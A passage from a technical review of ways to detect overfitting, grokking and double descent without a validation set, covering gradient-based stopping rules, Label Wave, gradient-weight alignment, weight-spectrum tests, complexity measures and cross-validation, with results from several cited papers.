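Signal strength is the hardest to know in advance, because measuring it requires knowing which feature is the true one. It also matters more than the starting weight. Reducing the starting θ from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the wait from 3,100 to about 4,250, while making the feature ten times weaker makes the wait ten times longer. With weight decay of 0.001, a model with the stronger feature reaches 95% test accuracy at time 390, while one with a feature ten times weaker never reaches it, even though both have 99.9% training accuracy after the fast phase.

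## What do predictions and gradients on the training set reveal about overfitting?

Training accuracy and training loss are averages, so they don't show how a network handles individual examples. Several methods use predictions or gradients on individual examples, nearly all of them to decide when to stop training without a validation set (early stopping). Some check whether the gradients from different examples still point in similar directions, and one checks whether the network's predictions have stopped changing.

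### Gradients that look like noise

The training gradient is an average over the examples that happen to be in the training set, so another sample would give a slightly different gradient. In *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017) propose stopping when the gradient is no larger than these chance differences. With n training examples and K weights, training stops when

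(1/K) · Σ n·gₖ²/vₖ < 1

where gₖ is the average gradient for weight k and vₖ is its variance across examples. Suppose the gradients for one weight vary across 100 examples with a standard deviation of 2. Their average is then uncertain by about 0.2. An average of 0.6 adds 9 to the sum, which suggests that there is something left to learn. An average of 0.1 adds only 0.25 and could easily be chance.

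One test used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 200 breast-cancer samples. Setting aside 60 of them for validation did not help decide when to stop, because the validation loss fell throughout the run. With the gradient rule, all 200 samples could be used for training. The rule stopped training slightly too early, but the test loss at that point was still lower than the classifier trained on 140 samples ever reached.

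The gradient rule did less well when validation data were plentiful. In one MNIST run, stopping with a validation set of 10,000 images gave a test loss of about 0.09. The gradient rule stopped too early, with a test loss of about 0.12, even though its network had 10,000 more training images.

Mahsereci and colleagues assume that a training run passes through better weights before reaching the lowest training loss. They also built artificial problems where this was false, by choosing starting weights from which the model could not overfit. The stopping rule still ended those runs, and the models underfitted, so a stop signal is not evidence that further training would do harm.

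The rule also assumes that all weights converge at about the same rate, which is doubtful in epoch-wise double descent. If 90 weights have converged and add 0.5 each, while 10 slow ones add 4 each, the average is 0.85 and training stops before the network learns the slow features that could bring a second descent. Mahsereci and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately to groups of weights, such as layers, but this helps only if the slow weights form a group of their own. *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* (2021) adds that the method needs tuning and does not carry over to optimisers with momentum.

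### Gradients that differ between batches

Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, compare the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two batches of training examples. The gradient disparity is the length of their difference:

D = ‖g₁ − g₂‖

Gradient disparity comes from a bound on how much worse a network does on one batch after a training step on a different batch than after a step on the same batch. A large disparity means that each step mainly fits details of one batch, which suggests memorisation. In practice, the disparity is averaged over all pairs among five batches, after rescaling the losses to make early and late epochs comparable. Training stops once the disparity has risen in five epochs, which must be consecutive in one version of the rule but not in the other.

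They tested the method on small datasets against five-fold cross-validation, which trains five networks, each on four-fifths of the data. With 256 MNIST digits, gradient disparity led to a test loss of 0.66, compared with 1.12 for cross-validation. With 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 37.0% with gradient disparity and 36.0% with cross-validation. They suggest that the advantage comes from training on all the examples.

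A third test used knee scans. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Finding in the scan | Cross-validation, any five rises | Disparity, any five rises | Cross-validation, five consecutive rises | Disparity, five consecutive rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 71.0% | 72.7% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
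| Ligament tear | 79.8% | 81.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Meniscal tear | 73.5% | 74.1% | 72.1% | 73.8% |

Disparity did better in every comparison, by about half a point to two points. But for two of the three findings, waiting for five consecutive rises added 10 to 16 points with either method, so how long to wait mattered far more than which signal to use. For ligament tears, waiting longer with disparity also raised the test loss from 0.84 to 1.14, so the network ranked patients better but its probabilities got worse.

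Forouzesh and Thiran leave epoch-wise double descent to future work, and they point out that gradient disparity is uninformative when gradients are very small. Small gradients are normal on a grokking plateau, where the network already fits its training examples.

*Optimization Variance* (2021), a paper on double descent, uses a related measure of how much a network's update depends on which training batch it draws. This measure can also fall, rise and fall again during training, though the paper leaves open why. In one of Forouzesh and Thiran's comparisons, on MNIST with 50% random labels, stopping by optimisation variance gave a test error of 34%, compared with 26% for training to the end and 18% for cross-validation.

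### Counting changed predictions

Label Wave, which Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) introduce in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, uses only the predicted labels. After each epoch t, it counts the training examples whose predicted label has changed:

PC(t) = number of examples with ŷ(t) ≠ ŷ(t − 1)

The method averages this count over the last few epochs and keeps the network from the epoch where the average reaches its first local minimum. If the counts over five epochs are 900, 600, 400, 500 and 700, averaging over two epochs gives 750, 500, 450 and 600. The method keeps the network from the epoch where the average is 450, one epoch after the lowest raw count.

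The idea comes from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. The count fell while the network learned general patterns and rose when it began to fit the wrong labels. The wrong labels also disturbed its predictions on correctly labelled images. After test error reached its minimum, the network could not classify more than half of these images correctly for eight epochs in a row. The count fell again as the network memorised more of the examples. A low count can therefore mean either that the network generalises well or that it has memorised its examples.

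In this setting, the network chosen by Label Wave had a test accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 81.8% at the best epoch in the run. Using a validation set gave 80.3% when 5% of the data was held out and 77.4% when 30% was. Across many networks and datasets, with noise levels up to 80%, the network chosen by Label Wave was within one percentage point of the best epoch. These small gaps are only approximate, because in two settings its listed accuracy exceeds the best epoch's, which is impossible within the same runs.

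Label Wave necessarily misses a second descent. This probably does little harm at high noise levels, because in Stephenson and Lee's networks the second minimum was lower than the first only when noise was below 10%. Yuan and colleagues tested no artificial noise level below 10%, so their experiments mostly cover cases in which the first minimum is the right one. They say the method does not apply with very little or no noise, because the count may then never rise.

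Label Wave also fails on a grokking plateau. When training accuracy is 100%, every predicted label equals the given one, so the count is zero and stays there through the plateau and the jump in test accuracy. Because Label Wave stops when the count no longer reaches new minimums, it would end training soon after memorisation.

Yuan and colleagues computed the count on as few as 250 examples, but the networks were trained on a much larger set, so their results provide little evidence about a project with only 250 examples in total.

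### Gradient-weight alignment

In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) compare each example's gradient with the current weights w. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, its alignment is the cosine of the angle between −gᵢ and w:

γᵢ = −gᵢ · w / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

A positive value means that a step on this example would enlarge the weights roughly along their present direction. A negative value means that the example pushes against what the network has learned. Gradient-weight alignment (GWA) combines these values into one number:

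GWA = mean of γ / (excess kurtosis of γ + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. Dividing by it lowers GWA when a few unusual examples have extreme alignments. With a mean of 0.1, GWA is 0.083 for a normal distribution but only 0.024 if the excess kurtosis is 3.

The constant 1.2 should keep the denominator positive, but a distribution with two separate peaks can have an excess kurtosis below −1.2, which would make the denominator negative. Hölzl and colleagues report that two peaks sometimes appear late in training and list this as a limitation of the measure.

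GWA measures alignment only for the readout, because including earlier layers made the signal worse. The readout's gradient for an example is the product of the readout's input features and the errors in the predicted probabilities, both of which training already computes. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, GWA added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, while one check on a 1% validation set took 16 seconds.

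To choose a network, they train for a fixed number of steps and take the point with the highest GWA, ignoring the first 10% of training. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. ViT is a transformer for images and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. The wrong labels come from human annotators.

| Network and training data | 10% validation | 1% validation | Label Wave | Gradient disparity | GWA |
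|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.00 | 79.22 | 81.57 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | 78.31 | 78.70 | 78.37 | 77.56 | 78.93 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.02 | 74.66 | 75.70 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.02 | 67.22 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.84 | 89.25 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | 85.33 | 86.05 | 85.14 | 84.95 | 86.08 |
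| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.23 | 71.23 | 71.25 |

GWA beat the 10% validation split in seven of the eight rows and the 1% split in four. Many of the gaps are smaller than the spread between runs, which reached 2.3 points for GWA in one row.

GWA also trains on more data in this comparison because it holds out none for validation. When Hölzl and colleagues trained every network on the same 90% of the data, stopping with the 10% validation split did better than GWA in all eight cases, by 0.01 to 0.35 points. GWA's advantage over that split therefore comes from the extra training images. Its stopping points were slightly worse, but close enough to be useful when validation data are unavailable.

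Hölzl and colleagues report that Label Wave did not outperform the validation baselines in any experiment. In four rows of their table it beats one of the two validation splits, but it never beats both. Yuan and colleagues got better results with Label Wave, possibly because most of their tests had more label noise. Gradient disparity did even worse than Label Wave, because its looser stopping rule always ended training too early and its stricter one usually did not take effect.

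GWA also rose sharply when a network trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels began to memorise them. It then fell, while validation accuracy stayed at chance throughout. Hölzl and colleagues consider this pattern distinctive, but a rise in GWA alone does not show that a network is learning anything general.

Weight decay makes alignment even harder to interpret on a grokking plateau. When gradient descent with weight decay converges, the loss gradient exactly balances the decay term, so the average of −gᵢ is parallel to w whether the network has memorised its examples or learned the rule.

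Unlike Label Wave, GWA uses the highest value in the whole run, so it could in principle select an epoch in a second descent. Hölzl and colleagues did not test this. They call the measure particularly valuable when data are scarce, but their smallest dataset had 50,000 training images. For a small project, the individual alignments may be more useful than the average. Among the noisy CIFAR-10 images they display, nearly all those with strongly negative alignment had wrong labels, so the values could help find labels worth checking.

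### Oscillations early in training

According to Xu, neither training loss nor training accuracy predicts grokking. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict it from small oscillations in the training loss. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they took the loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and calculated the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is proportional to their average squared size.

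With half the table as training data, a map of this energy across the settings resembled a map of validation accuracy at step 10,000. In one example, a network memorised its training set within 300 steps and generalised after about 7,000, so the first 400 steps cover little more than memorisation. Calculating the energy requires no held-out data, and Notsawo and colleagues used validation accuracy only to check the prediction.

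The evidence is mainly this resemblance between two maps. The paper gives no threshold for predicting grokking and no error rate. It also counts every network that generalises as grokking, even without a delay. Some of the failures may only have been slow runs. At the default learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 1, decay alone takes about 7,000 steps to halve the weights, so 10,000 steps may be too few when weight decay is weaker.

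A more basic problem is that the data followed an exact rule in every run, so the method may show which training settings suit such data, but not whether a new dataset contains a rule at all. One could check this by training on random labels with the same settings and seeing whether the oscillations differ. The networks also processed the whole training set at every step. With small batches, the loss fluctuates from batch to batch anyway, which could hide the oscillations.

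### Warning signals tested on grokking runs

In *ILDR*, a paper whose main measure requires held-out examples, Golwala (2026) also tests a gradient signal during the plateau. The signal is a moving average of the gradient over roughly the last 100 steps, and it triggers when its magnitude falls below half its value at step 3,000.

In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, test accuracy passed 95% between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The flag appeared about 2,000 steps before test accuracy passed 95% in three runs and 300 to 6,500 steps after in the other five. All three early flags appeared at step 3,100, the first measurement after the baseline, so an unusually high baseline could explain them. All eight networks grokked, so these runs don't show how often the flag would appear in a network that never generalises.

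*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) draws on 466 training runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST, including some that looked like grokking but never generalised. Alarms based on a single signal failed on those runs. In the arithmetic runs, no method gave useful forecasts while keeping false alarms to 5%. Thresholds fitted to one task did not work on the other.

In a separate experiment, Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each learned to copy repeated sequences. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs crossed the best possible training-loss threshold in almost exactly the order in which they learned to copy, but the median crossing came only 50 steps earlier, when the change was already under way.

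For some models, no signal from training predictions or gradients could reveal overfitting. Two copies of the ridge-regression model in *To Grok Grokking* could differ only in the size of the random starting weights that don't affect predictions on the training examples. Their predictions and loss gradients on the training set would be identical at every step, yet one may generalise thousands of steps later than the other. GWA would differ between them, but only because it divides by the norm of the weights.

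## What can be read from the weights and the learned function without labels?

The two ridge-regression models with identical training predictions have different weights, so they make different predictions on new inputs, including unlabelled ones. The weights and the learned function can therefore contain information about generalisation that the training predictions lack. It is hard to find a number that reflects generalisation and little else.

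### The record of general measures

A generalisation measure is a number, computed without a validation set, that should increase with the gap between test error and training error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such measures, covering more than 40. For the main analysis, they trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each, such as depth, learning rate and weight decay. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the gap.

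The measures they compared include:

- **Parameter norm.** This adds up the squares of all the weights.
- **Path norm.** This multiplies the squared weights along every path from an input to an output and adds up the products.
- **Spectral bound.** This grows with the product of the layers' largest singular values, which limits how far the network can stretch its inputs.
- **Margin.** This is the lead of the correct class's logit over the next highest one. A small margin should mean a large gap.
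- **Sharpness.** This measures how small a change to the weights can push the training error above 10%. In the most successful version, the size of the change is relative to the size of each weight.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by rank correlation, the share of network pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
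|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | 23% |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 54% |
| Margin | 0.12 | 56% |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 74% |
| True gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 | 86% |

Some of these scores make the measures look more informative than they are. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranked networks correctly by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.36, almost as much as the path norm. The path norm does carry some information beyond depth, because its correlation was positive for each of the seven settings. The relative version of sharpness also had a positive correlation for all seven.

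Because an average can hide consistent failures, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) judged 24 measures by their worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. Using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, they tested whether each measure moved in the same direction as the generalization gap when a setting changed. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time for at least one kind of change. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth.

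Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show how a measure can predict test error in one setting and fail in another. A theorem bounds the machine's test error by the norm of its weights, and the bound may track the error well across datasets. But doubling all the weights of a trained classifier doubles the norm without changing its predictions, so the test error stays the same.

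Training can change the norm in a similar way. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) tracks the path norm of a 50-layer image classifier trained on small pictures of clothing. With gradient descent and momentum, the network reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam, an adaptive optimiser, it reached 100% at about epoch 114, and its path norm then kept rising. Test error was similar in both runs. Zhang and Louis suggest that growing logits cause the rise, so a change in the norm late in training may reflect only growing confidence.

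They also found that a measure combining sharpness with the weight norm gave nearly the same values for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although their test errors differed widely. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) likewise finds that single scores of this kind explain little, and treats sharpness and complexity as two separate coordinates. It cites earlier work in which adding the norm to sharpness helped explain the difference between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones.

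Zhang and Louis got better results from a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. It doesn't depend on the training run, so it has the same value at every epoch and can't show when to stop training. It might help judge whether the labels follow a pattern that suits the architecture, but it ignores feature learning, which some networks need in order to leave a grokking plateau.

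The parameter norm and path norm require only the weights, while margin and sharpness also require the labelled training examples. These measures rank networks, but none has a general threshold. The two large comparisons also concern separate, finished networks, whereas someone with a single network on a plateau wants to compare it with its own later states.

### Two tests on weight matrices

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, offers thresholds and needs only the weights. Its developer, Charles Martin, also helped apply it to grokking in Prakash and Martin (2025), *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, and Prakash and Martin (2026), *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*.

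The first test looks for a heavy tail in each layer's spectrum. For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, the tool computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. If the weights were independent random numbers with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues would lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². Training pushes some of them far above this range, and in many trained layers the density of large eigenvalues falls off as a power law:

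density(x) ∝ x^(−α)

With α = 2, there are a quarter as many eigenvalues near 2x as near x, for ranges of equal width. With α = 4, there are only a sixteenth as many, so the tail is much thinner. The tool chooses the starting point x₀ at which a power law fits the tail best. If k eigenvalues lie above x₀, the estimate is

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(xᵢ/x₀)

According to the theory behind the tool, an exponent α above about 5 or 6 means that a layer is still close to random. Values from 2 up to that range indicate useful learning, with 2 as the ideal, and values below 2 indicate overfitting. The estimate is imprecise in small layers. Its standard error is about (α − 1)/√k, where k is the number of eigenvalues used, so an exponent of 4 estimated from 30 eigenvalues has a standard error of about 0.55.

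The second test randomly shuffles the weights in the matrix. This destroys any correlations between the weights but keeps their values, so the eigenvalues should now fall within the range for random numbers. Prakash and Martin call any eigenvalue that still lies far above this range a correlation trap. They prove that a single very large weight is enough to produce one. In a layer with 200 rows and 200 columns, that weight would have to be about 28 times as large as the layer's typical weight. The test therefore mainly detects extreme individual weights.

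### The late collapse called anti-grokking

Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps (two million epochs), without weight decay and with starting weights eight times the usual size. Liu and colleagues had also enlarged the starting weights to produce grokking on MNIST, but they used weight decay. In Prakash and Martin's run, test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late fall anti-grokking. They also saw it in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where average test accuracy fell from 97% after grokking to 68% in the late phase.

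The table gives the average exponent and the average number of traps per layer. The MNIST figures are from steps 100,000, 1,000,000 and 10,000,000.

| Phase | MNIST exponent | MNIST traps | Modular addition exponent | Modular addition traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalisation | 4.0 | 0 | 4.10 | 0 |
| Generalisation | 2.9 | 0 | 2.02 | 0 |
| Late collapse | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.89 | 4.9 |

On MNIST, the exponent fell throughout and ended below the threshold of 2. On modular addition, it rose during the collapse from about 2 to 3.89, close to its value before grokking. An exponent of about 4 therefore can't show whether such a network has yet to generalise or has already stopped doing so. The traps do separate these two cases. Prakash and Martin treat the traps as the primary signal and the exponent as a secondary one.

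Neither test would have identified the plateau. An exponent of 4.0 is within the theory's range for useful learning, and there were no traps before or during generalisation. On MNIST, the first layer's exponent before generalisation was 5.0, at the edge of the near-random range, but the second layer's was only 2.9. A variant with starting weights four times the usual size had a clearer early value, averaging 6.4, but its training accuracy averaged only 73% in the early phase, so for much of that phase the network had not yet memorised its examples.

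The warning of collapse is also less precise than the thresholds suggest. The 2025 paper reports that the exponent drops below 2 before test accuracy falls, but the 2026 paper reports that it drops just afterwards. In a run with weight decay, two traps appeared in the first layer and one in the second, although test accuracy declined only slightly. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have many layers with exponents below 2. Prakash and Martin regard this as a possible hidden fault, but it could equally be a false alarm.

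The evidence for the collapse itself is stronger. In the MNIST network, the strongest input pattern in the first layer changed from noise to a smooth ring and then to something resembling the digit 8, as though the layer had stored a particular example. Four other measures, including the weight norm and the share of inactive units, changed during grokking but didn't clearly identify the collapse. The cause is less certain because the MNIST network used an adaptive optimiser without weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues had seen late instability under the same conditions, so the optimiser may have contributed.

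All the networks Prakash and Martin tested generalised at some point, so their results don't show how the tests would turn out on networks that memorise their examples and never generalise. Training the same networks on random labels would be a simple way to find out.

### Predictions at new, unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled inputs are often much easier to obtain than labelled ones, and for some models they are enough to reveal poor generalisation. In the default ridge-regression experiment in *To Grok Grokking*, the labels have a typical size of about 0.03. When the model has just fitted its training set, its predictions for new inputs have a typical size of about 0.8, because the random starting weights still affect them. We can tell that these predictions are far too large without knowing the correct labels for the new inputs. In classification the mismatch would be harder to spot, because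 the output is always one of the known classes.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* uses unlabelled inputs in a more general way, by estimating how many parameters a network effectively uses at a given set of inputs. Suppose a model's prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the n training labels:

f(x) = s₁(x)·y₁ + … + s_n(x)·y_n

The effective number of parameters is then n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + s_n(x)² over the chosen inputs. A model that always predicts the average label gives each label a weight of 1/n, so it has one effective parameter. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example has n effective parameters, and one that averages the labels of the five nearest has n/5. The number rises as predictions depend more on a few individual labels.

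When the loss is squared error, each small training step changes a neural network's prediction by approximately a weighted sum of the labels, although the prediction itself is not such a sum. Adding up the steps gives the weights s, plus a term that depends on the network's predictions before training. The calculation needs gradients at every training input and every new input at each step, so one must choose the new inputs before training starts and cannot apply the method to a network that is already trained. The learning rate also has to be small, and the method as described covers networks with a single output.

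The numbers for training inputs and new inputs move apart in both double descent and grokking. In networks trained to tell cats from dogs, the number for training inputs rose steadily with width, while the number for new inputs fell beyond the interpolation threshold. In grokking runs where generalisation came later, the two numbers also separated later. The paper presents this separation as a way to measure benign overfitting.

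A large separation does not guarantee a useful model, however. Minimum-norm linear regression with 100 examples and 1,000 independent features, all equally likely to matter, has 100 effective parameters at training inputs, because each prediction reproduces one label exactly, but only about 11 at new inputs. In the earlier linear regression example, the excess error at this ratio of features to examples was 0.93, barely better than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. The model depends little on individual labels at new inputs because its predictions there are close to zero, not because it has learned the rule.

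The measure can also miss the cause of a delay. In ridge regression, the random starting weights enter only through the term for the initial predictions, which the effective number does not include. The method gives a trend but no threshold, and its grokking experiments followed networks that eventually generalised.

### Compression and the local learning coefficient

A network that has found a rule should need a shorter description than one that has stored every answer. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) estimates the length of this description by lossy compression, which discards detail in the weights that has little effect on what the network does. In networks trained on modular multiplication, the estimated length rose during memorisation. It then fell as test accuracy improved in a regularised network, but stayed high in an unregularised one, which never generalised.

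This experiment includes a run that did not generalise, but the two networks also differed in regularisation, which can simplify the weights by itself. A regularised network trained on random labels would be a better comparison. If its complexity stayed high, the fall in complexity in the generalising network would be a sign of generalisation and not merely of weight decay. The fall happens as the network generalises, so it can confirm the change but gives little advance warning.

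In principle, compression offers an absolute test of whether a network has found some regularity in its training data. Half of the division table modulo 97 contains 4,656 equations. A random answer carries log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, so storing 4,656 random answers takes about 30,700 bits. If a network that gets them all right compresses to much less than that, it must have found some regularity, because random labels almost never have a shorter description. The test is nearly useless for very small datasets. A hundred labels in ten classes carry only about 330 bits, or roughly 40 bytes, and a neural network is very unlikely to compress to so little, whether or not it has learned a rule.

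The local learning coefficient measures complexity by how much room the weights have to move before the training loss rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^c

and c is the coefficient. If there is one weight w and the loss is w², the loss stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, so c is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is wider for small ε and c is 1/4. A smaller coefficient means a simpler solution. For large networks, researchers estimate it by taking noisy steps around the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

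c ≈ n · (average nearby loss − loss at the trained weights) / ln n

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory behind this coefficient to grokking. Calculating the coefficient requires the training examples and their labels, but no validation set. No general threshold separates memorisation from generalisation, because the coefficient also depends on the architecture and the task. Howe describes earlier work that used it to identify stages of training, but only in retrospect.

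In the ridge regression example, the two models differ only in directions that don't affect the training loss, so the loss has exactly the same shape around both. The models therefore can't be distinguished by their local learning coefficients, or by any measure of sharpness that doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

### Curvature as an early warning

During training, curvature may change before test accuracy does. Xu measures this with two batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a gradient step on A and then on B, while another takes them in the opposite order. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the resulting weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights and η is the step size, the commutator defect is

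D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖ · ‖η·g_B‖)

If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order of the two steps would not matter and the defect D would be zero. A large defect means that a step on one batch substantially changes the gradient for the other. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. Each measurement takes four gradient calculations and requires only labelled training examples.

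On SCAN, the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and did not occur in the other. On the bracket task, it came 200 to 65,000 steps before generalisation. Xu also altered the training updates to test whether this curvature matters. Adding noise made SCAN networks generalise about 32% sooner than the fastest normal run, while suppressing the relevant part of the updates delayed or prevented generalisation.

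The timing of the alarm is a poor guide to how long generalisation will take to follow. In three SCAN runs that differed only in random seed, the alarm came at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, and generalisation followed at steps 1,800, 16,000 and 4,000. Xu reports that lead time and grokking time follow a power law very closely. But lead time is grokking time minus the step of the alarm, so when the alarm comes very early, the two are almost equal. A close fit between them doesn't make it possible to predict grokking time from the alarm.

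False alarms are a more serious concern. Xu reports none in six comparison runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of these networks grokked. But a false alarm is an alarm in a network that doesn't generalise, so ruling one out requires checking whether the defect crossed the threshold in those runs. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, well above the tenfold part of the criterion. The alarm may therefore be common in networks that never generalise.

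One group of signals in Howe's forecasting study came from the spectrum of the network's internal representations and required no labels. In the first round of validation, these signals gave a median warning of 34,200 steps before grokking. Howe then fixed the criteria in advance and tested the signals on new runs, where they predicted grokking in networks that could not generalise. They had mostly been detecting the changes Howe had made to training to speed up or delay grokking, not grokking itself.

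Other forecasts in the study failed for a related reason. On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new runs of the same kind, with no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. It failed when Howe changed the training, for example by holding the weight norm fixed, because the features that had prevented false alarms no longer meant the same thing. In the arithmetic runs, some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising.

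### Internal signals in language models

Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and route each piece of text through only a few of them. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses these routes to follow generalisation during the pretraining of a seven-billion-parameter model. It tracks how similar the routes are for different examples and how consistent they are within the network. Both increased as the model moved from memorising to generalising, which could happen well after it had memorised the data in question.

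Measuring the routes doesn't require a validation set or further training, but it does require a model with experts. The paper leaves an equivalent for ordinary networks to future work. The evidence is a trend in one large model that did generalise, so it doesn't provide a threshold for other models. Similar routes also aren't sufficient evidence of generalisation, because a model that sent every example to the same experts would have the highest possible similarity even if it had learned nothing.

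For the 30 small language models that learned to copy repeated sequences, Howe obtained earlier warnings by watching a component with a known function. Such models copy partly by using an attention head that attends to the previous token (a word or part of a word). This head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability to copy appeared. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy, ten because their training text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer, and the method gave no false alarms on them.

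Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The head now formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, causing ten false alarms. Also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time removed all ten and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the models that learned to copy.

This approach requires detailed knowledge of the task. Nanda and colleagues' measures do too, because they depend on knowing the frequencies the network uses for addition. Some of the measures Chou and colleagues used to track the representation also require test labels. For an ordinary dataset of photographs or patient records, nobody yet knows which internal component to watch, or how to build comparison networks that resemble the real one but cannot generalise.

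## How can one decide when there are too few examples for a validation set?

No measure computed from the training set or the weights has a threshold that works on a new task. Someone with a few hundred examples can still consider how often each interpretation of the curve is correct in ordinary training, and can get some test evidence from cross-validation, which holds out different examples in turn.

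### How common double descent and grokking are

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a 2025 position paper, argues that neither double descent nor grokking is a practical concern in most applications. According to the paper, suitable regularisation removes the double-descent peak, and ordinary training usually includes some, such as weight decay or early stopping. Clear cases of grokking come from small algorithmic datasets or from networks with greatly enlarged starting weights. Studies that used other data and did not enlarge the starting weights report no delay in generalisation.

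The evidence on when double descent occurs is mixed. *Can we avoid Double Descent in Deep Neural Networks?* (2023) describes it as the consistent pattern for standard image classifiers, sometimes even without label noise. *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) summarises earlier work as finding it in large models trained on small datasets with noisy labels. The 2023 paper also shows that constraints on training can prevent the peak, so the disagreement is mainly about training without suitable constraints. Anyone without a validation set may end up training this way, because early stopping and the tuning of weight decay usually depend on one. The peak remained when Nakkiran and colleagues used too little weight decay on CIFAR-100.

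Contrary to the position paper, Humayun and colleagues call grokking widespread in practical settings. In their image classifiers with ordinary starting weights, however, only accuracy on adversarial examples improved late. To delay the improvement in ordinary test accuracy on MNIST, they multiplied the starting weights by eight, which fits the position paper's account.

Language models provide stronger counterevidence. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested models with 35 to 130 million parameters on five grammatical phenomena and split the test material by the models' exposure to it during training. Accuracy rose first on the part that stood in for training examples and later on the part that stood in for new ones. Random splits of the same sizes did not explain the lag. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* also reports delayed generalisation, but it adapts the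 definition because most large language models see each text only about once. Neither study shows a network that fits a small, fixed training set perfectly, stays near chance on new examples and then improves on them.

The lack of reported late improvements is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because few people train a network for a hundred times longer than it takes to fit the data, and some may go unseen. Nobody knows how often they occur with small sets of photographs or patient records, so it is reasonable to assume at first that training for much longer will not help. A plateau before grokking is a serious possibility when an exact rule determines the answers. An epoch-wise double descent peak in test error is most plausible when some labels are wrong and training error has only just reached zero.

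### Cross-validation in place of a validation set

Cross-validation tests every example without permanently giving any of them up. In the k-fold version, one divides the n examples at random into k equal groups, called folds, and trains k networks, each on all the folds except one. Each network then predicts the labels in the fold it has not seen. If eᵢ is the error on example i, the estimate is

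cross-validation error = (e₁ + … + e_n)/n

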